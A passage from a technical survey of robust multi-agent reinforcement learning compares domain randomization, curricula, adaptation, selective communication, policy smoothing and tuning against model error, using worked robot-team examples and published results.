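Randomization cannot cover an effect the simulator leaves out. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment with a four-legged robot in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of the robot's actuators, and then randomized only what was still uncertain. A total variation set does include outcomes the simulator treats as impossible, but a team cannot learn to respond to a state it never meets in training.

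In the small warehouse simulation, which is the most direct comparison on a cooperative task, training on the worst demand pattern reduced recirculation much more than training on randomly drawn patterns did.

### Choosing which variants to train on

With uniform sampling, a team may do much of its training on variants that it has already mastered or cannot yet learn from. In unsupervised environment design, a second program, called the teacher, chooses the variants. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomization as the special case in which the teacher assigns every variant the same value and so picks at random.

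Many teachers search for variants with high regret, which are not always those with the lowest return. In the invented example of two cities, the trained team's return was far lower in the cold city, but its regret was higher in the mild one. A teacher searching for high regret would therefore choose the mild city, while one searching for low return would choose the cold city, where the team has little left to gain.

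In practice, teachers rely on estimates of regret. For tasks that end in success or failure, a newer approach favours variants the agent solves only some of the time. A common score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when p is 50% and zero for variants the agent always or never solves.

With several agents, the teacher can also choose the partners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) introduces MAESTRO, which selects environments and partners jointly because the difficulty of one can depend on the other. If training reaches an equilibrium, the resulting policy minimizes the maximum regret. Like an uncertainty set, this gives a worst-case guarantee, but only over the environments and partners that the teacher can produce.

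*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* replaced regret with return and got better results, but found that favouring low returns can select cases too difficult to learn from. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents only through self-play, across many environments, and they could then cooperate with new partners in environments they had never seen. Training in varied environments may therefore discourage habits that work only with one partner in one environment. Neither study isolates the effect of changed dynamics on a team whose members have already trained together.

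*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* uses a curriculum to train agents for uncertainty in several variables at once, such as states, actions and rewards. This addresses Li and colleagues' finding that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to others.

### Adapting after deployment

Agents can also learn about their environment from experience. In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a robot uses its recent movements to estimate how the environment is affecting it, and its policy uses this estimate to choose actions. A related method, the hybrid internal model (HIM), guides the robot's actions with predictions of how a simulated robot would respond.

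Adaptation assumes that training covered conditions similar to those at deployment, that the agent can infer from its history which conditions apply, and that those conditions last long enough for the agent to benefit. If so, adaptation can outperform any fixed compromise between conditions. In Grand-Clément's example with two possible models, memory nearly doubled the robust value.

Adapting is harder for a team because agents with separate histories can adapt at different times. Suppose each beam-lifting robot makes ten moves on its way to the site. If it slips at least once, it decides that the floor is slippery and waits two steps before lifting. Otherwise it lifts at once. With a slip probability of 0.05, each robot has a 40% chance of slipping on the way, so 48% of the time the two choose different plans, lift at different moments and tip the beam. Their expected reward is about −2.5,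 compared with 2.49 if they never waited and 8.85 if they always waited two steps.

More evidence makes the robots less likely to choose different plans. If each robot makes 100 moves on the way, the chance of a mismatch falls to about 1%, and the expected reward rises to 8.63. Adaptation is therefore most dangerous early on, when one robot has noticed the change and the other has not. A team could avoid this by changing plans only at an agreed time or after exchanging messages. On a perfect floor, neither robot slips, so they lift at once and earn 10, while the robust plan earns 9.

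#### A test on two real robots

*IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares domain randomization, two adaptive methods and its own method on a pair of ground robots. All policies were trained in simulation and ran on the real robots without further training. The table gives success rates over ten runs per task, calculated from the published collision and timeout rates.

| Task | Domain randomization | RMA | HIM | IDEA |
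|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach random goals | 30% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Cross a field of obstacles | 70% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Take turns through a narrow gate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Cross a maze | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

In total, domain randomization succeeded in 14 of 40 runs, RMA in 21, HIM in 20 and IDEA in 36. The differences between domain randomization, RMA and HIM could be due to chance, but IDEA's lead is too large for that. The comparison included neither an ordinary team nor one trained against an uncertainty set.

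Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the adaptive methods to robots adjusting only after a disturbance has affected them. They also report that the two robots finished their tasks up to 11.5 steps (2.3 seconds) apart. This does not show that unequal adaptation caused the gap, because the gap was similar with domain randomization, which does not adapt. Averaged over the four tasks, it was 8.1 steps with domain randomization, 8.0 with RMA and 8.6 with HIM.

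IDEA succeeds largely by making the real robots behave more like the simulated ones. Its policy chooses a simple command, such as moving 0.20 metres ahead, and a feedback controller on the robot corrects its motion as it moves. The robots moved 0.194 metres on average with this controller, compared with 0.134 under domain randomization. A robot that covers two thirds of the expected distance needs about 50% more steps, which may explain many of the timeouts.

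A bound shows why this helps. If the next state is off by at most ε on average, and the policy's expected return in simulation changes by at most L per unit of distance, the difference in return is at most γLε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, the return can fall by up to about 0.6 if the error is 0.006 metres, and by up to about 6.5 if it is 0.066 metres. Unlike the earlier bound based on total variation, this one shrinks as the displacement shrinks. It is weak near obstacles, however, because L is very large where one centimetre separates a safe passage from a crash.

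IDEA also trains on varied layouts and synchronizes the robots. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested these features together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Checking on teammates

IDEA synchronizes the robots by having each one report when it is ready for the next step. A designated robot then signals all of them to move. This would address the uneven timing that disrupted the construction robots. However, every step takes as long as the slowest robot needs, plus the time for the messages, and tasks took longer overall.

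*Teamwork and Coordination Under Model Uncertainty in DEC-POMDPs* (Kwak, Yang and colleagues, 2010) presents a more selective method. A planner first finds a policy for the whole team as if communication were free, which reduces the problem to one for a single agent. During execution, each agent considers communicating only at trigger points, when its best action depends on what a teammate has seen or a teammate's best action depends on what it has seen. It communicates if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for communicating.

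Kwak and colleagues compared their method with two others in which agents also communicate during execution. In one test, two agents had three steps to meet in a particular cell of a two-by-three grid and do a task together. They received a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 5 if one agent attempted the task alone. The true transition and observation probabilities differed randomly from those in the agents' model, with four levels of error. When the penalty for communicating was half the policy's expected value, the average reward was still positive with Kwak and colleagues' method but negative with the other two. In a second problem, where every action required close coordination, one of the older methods did slightly better.

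These results show that selective communication can work with an imperfect model, but the comparison did not include a team that prepared for the worst model and never communicated. The errors were also random, so some of them would have made the task easier.

Another weakness of the method is that the agents use the faulty model to decide whether to communicate. With a slip probability of 0.05, a beam robot that has arrived should estimate a 77% chance that its partner has too. Lifting without asking is then worth 5.48, and lifting only if the partner is there is worth 7.74, so asking is worth up to 2.26. But in the nominal model the partner always arrives, so asking seems worthless and the robot never does it.

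*Teamwork in Distributed POMDPs* (Kwak, Yang and colleagues, 2011) partly addresses this by multiplying the estimated gain from communication by a markup factor, so that agents communicate more often than they would using the model's estimate alone. This helps if the model underestimates the gain, but the markup has no effect if the estimated gain is zero, as it is for the beam robots.

A fixed rule to look before lifting avoids the problem. The table is for robots that can see each other without a penalty and lift as soon as both are in place. As before, each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.5.

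| Plan | No slipping | Slip probability 0.05 | Slip probability 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at once | 10.00 | 2.49 | −3.33 |
| Always wait two steps | 9.00 | 8.85 | 3.74 |
| Look, then lift when both are ready | 10.00 | 9.76 | 9.05 |

The robots that look do at least as well as the others on every floor, and they need neither an estimate of the slip probability nor an uncertainty set. If looking reduced the team's score by more than about 0.9 points in total, always waiting two steps would be better at a slip probability of 0.05. Robots that cannot see each other, or have to lift at a fixed time, would still need a plan that allows for slipping. Checking works best when the effect of a model error is visible before the team has to commit.

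### Smoother policies

A heating agent might choose a setting of 0.2 when its zone is at 20.0 degrees and 0.8 when it is at 20.1. A policy with such jumps can behave very differently after a slight change in conditions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents ERNIE, a method that discourages them. For each observation in training, the program searches for the small alteration that would most change the agent's output. It then adds a penalty proportional to the resulting change in output, so the agent learns to respond similarly to similar observations.

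The best alteration changes whenever the policy does, which can make training unstable, so ERNIE also calculates how each policy update will change the alteration. In a small navigation task with three agents, ERNIE took 1.83 seconds to train for 50 episodes, while ordinary training took 1.13 seconds.

#### What the theory covers

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, observations are off by at most ε, and the policy's action probabilities change by at most L per unit of observation. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the errors change the expected return by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 when Lε is 0.0001, but when Lε is 0.01 it is 200, which is the entire range of possible returns. The theorem covers errors in observations, and they leave changes in the transition model to future work.

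They also prove that a smooth environment has a smooth policy that is close to optimal. But the limit on how sharply this policy can change grows with |A| log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. For one heating zone with five levels, this factor is about 8. Bukharin and colleagues extend the result to teams by counting joint actions, so for ten such zones the factor is about 157 million, and the theorem guarantees almost no smoothness. The policy in the proof also chooses joint actions from the full state, which agents with separate histories cannot do.

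#### Traffic signals in changed conditions

The evidence on changed dynamics therefore comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained four traffic signals on a two-by-two grid and tested them with different car speeds, traffic flows and road networks. The table gives average rewards for COMA, a method that trains each agent's policy with a shared estimate of the team's return.

| Conditions | Ordinary COMA | COMA with ERNIE | Advantage of ERNIE |
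|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −93.97 | −78.39 | 15.58 |
| Cars at a different speed | −108.45 | −91.73 | 16.72 |

The ERNIE team had almost all of its advantage over the ordinary team before the speed changed. The raw drop in performance was 13.34 for the ERNIE team and 14.48 for the ordinary team, so ERNIE mostly improved performance in general.

ERNIE's effect on larger networks depended on the learning method. Bukharin and colleagues filled a four-by-four and a six-by-six grid with copies of the four trained signals. With QCOMBO, which learns values for each agent and for the whole team, ERNIE raised the reward from −402 to −217 on the smaller grid and from −321 to −153 on the larger one. With COMA, it lowered the reward slightly, from −384 to −394 on the smaller grid and from −331 to −337 on the larger one.

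In another test, Bukharin and colleagues ranked ten training runs of each method by reward. The best runs were equally good, but ERNIE improved the worst ones. ERNIE, like robust training in the building, may help partly by making learning more reliable.

#### When an abrupt response is right

Smoothing relies on changed conditions producing observations that are close to familiar ones and need similar actions. It cannot help when the same observation requires a different action, as when someone props open the door between two heated zones. Some tasks also need abrupt decisions, such as braking when an obstacle appears.

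Recent work on single agents tries to limit this cost. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains that applying the same smoothness limit in every situation can rule out the best policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, apply local limits instead. Their method gave a real four-legged robot smoother, more energy-efficient motion that coped with sudden changes in commanded speed. However, this result does not show whether the method would also cope with changed dynamics.

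### Better training settings

Tuning the settings of ordinary training can also make a team more robust, without any special method. By choosing the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues raised performance in undisturbed conditions by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. In half of the 18 tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. They recommend early stopping, a higher learning rate for the network that estimates returns, and the Leaky ReLU activation function, which keeps a network's units from becoming permanently inactive.

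The 34.78% gain is an average over 13 disturbances, only one of which changes the environment, so the gain for changed dynamics alone could be quite different. The tests covered three algorithms that train policies directly and did not include value factorization methods such as QMIX.

Li and colleagues chose the settings with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, and their early stopping rule saved the version of each team with the best combined score. The teams trained without disturbances, but the selection used their results under disturbances. Some of the improvement may therefore not extend to other disturbances.

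#### Comparing robust and ordinary methods

Li and colleagues also applied the tuned settings to ERNIE, and its robustness rose by 65.83%. That gain is relative to ERNIE with default settings, so it doesn't show whether tuned ERNIE is more robust than a tuned ordinary method. Suppose an ordinary method scores 100 by default and 134.78 after tuning. Tuned ERNIE would score higher, at 165.83, if its default score were also 100, but lower, at 132.66, if its default score were 80.

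Training against a contamination set is equivalent to lowering the discount factor, so tuning the discount factor can reproduce it. Li and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and found that smaller ones helped in tasks with short episodes. For value-based methods, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a contamination radius of about 0.04, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.90 corresponds to about 0.09.

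A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of training runs and the same changed conditions for tuning, then test them under conditions that neither had used. If the robust team still performed better, the uncertainty set would have contributed something beyond better settings.

### Combining the methods

Several of these approaches can be combined. In the bound γLε/(1 − γ), feedback control lowers ε, the error in each movement, and a smoother policy can lower L, the effect of that error on the return. ERNIE can be added to many existing learning algorithms, as tests by Li and colleagues illustrate. A team that normally checks on its members could also train against an uncertainty set to prepare for radio failures.

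Adaptation is harder to combine with a rectangular set. The adversary in such a set can choose a new model at every step, so the team can't use past experience to predict what it will do next. Engineers could instead let the team estimate the current conditions and then guard against a small set of models around that estimate. The four-legged robot's developers followed a similar order when they improved the actuator model before randomizing what remained uncertain. The agents in a team would also have to share the estimate, or each would guard against a different set. Smoothing can also interfere with adaptation, because an agent may need to react strongly to a small difference in its observations that indicates a change in the dynamics.

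Worst-case planning can also be added to a policy that is already trained, including one trained with domain randomization. Herremans and colleagues do this for single robots, using several learned models of the environment. Their planner stops planning ahead when the models' predictions differ too much. Without that safeguard, it did worse than the original policy in one of their tests. In a team, agents that plan separately from different observations could each choose cautious actions that don't fit together.
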